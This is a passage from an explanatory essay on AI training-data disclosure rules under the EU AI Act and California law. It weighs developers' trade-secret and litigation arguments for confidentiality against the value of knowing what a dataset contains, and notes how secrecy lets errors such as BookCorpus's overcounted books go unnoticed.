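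Orr mainly criticizes disclosures for listing what is in a dataset without explaining why the developer included it. They also make a process full of improvised decisions look tidy, which makes those decisions harder for outsiders to challenge. Leaving out the reasons is a serious omission for a closed corpus, because only the developer knows why it filtered the data as it did, whereas someone reusing an open corpus can at least experiment with its filters. Still, knowing the contents would be a large improvement on what most developers now provide. The doctors' notes company, for example, probably needs an accurate count of medical pages more than a long explanation of the developer's choices.

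Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose about their models. According to Orr, the December 2025 index found that training data was among the subjects developers were most secretive about, especially how they acquired the data and what its characteristics were. At that point, California's law was just about to take effect, and Blankvoort and colleagues had not found an EU summary from any of the six large developers, so the next index will better show whether the laws have made a difference.

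### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep some of this information secret. Training experiments show that the choice of text affects how well a model performs, so rivals would like to copy a better mixture or an unusual source. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors work out what to collect. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's, a change that Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes to increased competition. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) describes training data as "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets".

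Orr points out that copyright litigation also encourages developers to be vague, since a detailed list of sources could help someone sue them. Avoiding lawsuits is a much weaker reason for the law to protect secrecy, because the EU requires summaries partly so that rights holders can find out whether they have a claim.

The Commission accepted part of the argument about trade secrets, so developers don't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources or precisely how they curated the data. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, wanted exact figures for size and composition. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it objects that the Commission settled for broad ranges.

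California's lawyers respond that developers can comply by describing their data in general terms, and that xAI has yet to name any particular secret the law would force it to reveal. They also argue that the information helps people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law lists topics but doesn't define how much a developer must write about each.

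The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. A rival could use an exact filter threshold, the proportions of a training mix or the name of a little-known source. It would gain very little from learning that 2% of the text is medical, that nobody on the team checked the Latvian pages, or that a keyword rule removed some articles about breast cancer. The doctors' notes company would want to know those facts, and the EU's form requires none of them.

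The good summaries from small developers show that the form can be completed, but they are weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would lose by disclosing. Pleias had already published its corpus, so it had little left to disclose.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The creators of BookCorpus overcounted its books, and outsiders discovered this only because they could get the files. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works are in the data. If OpenAI made a similar mistake about GPT-6 Astra, probably nobody outside the company would notice.
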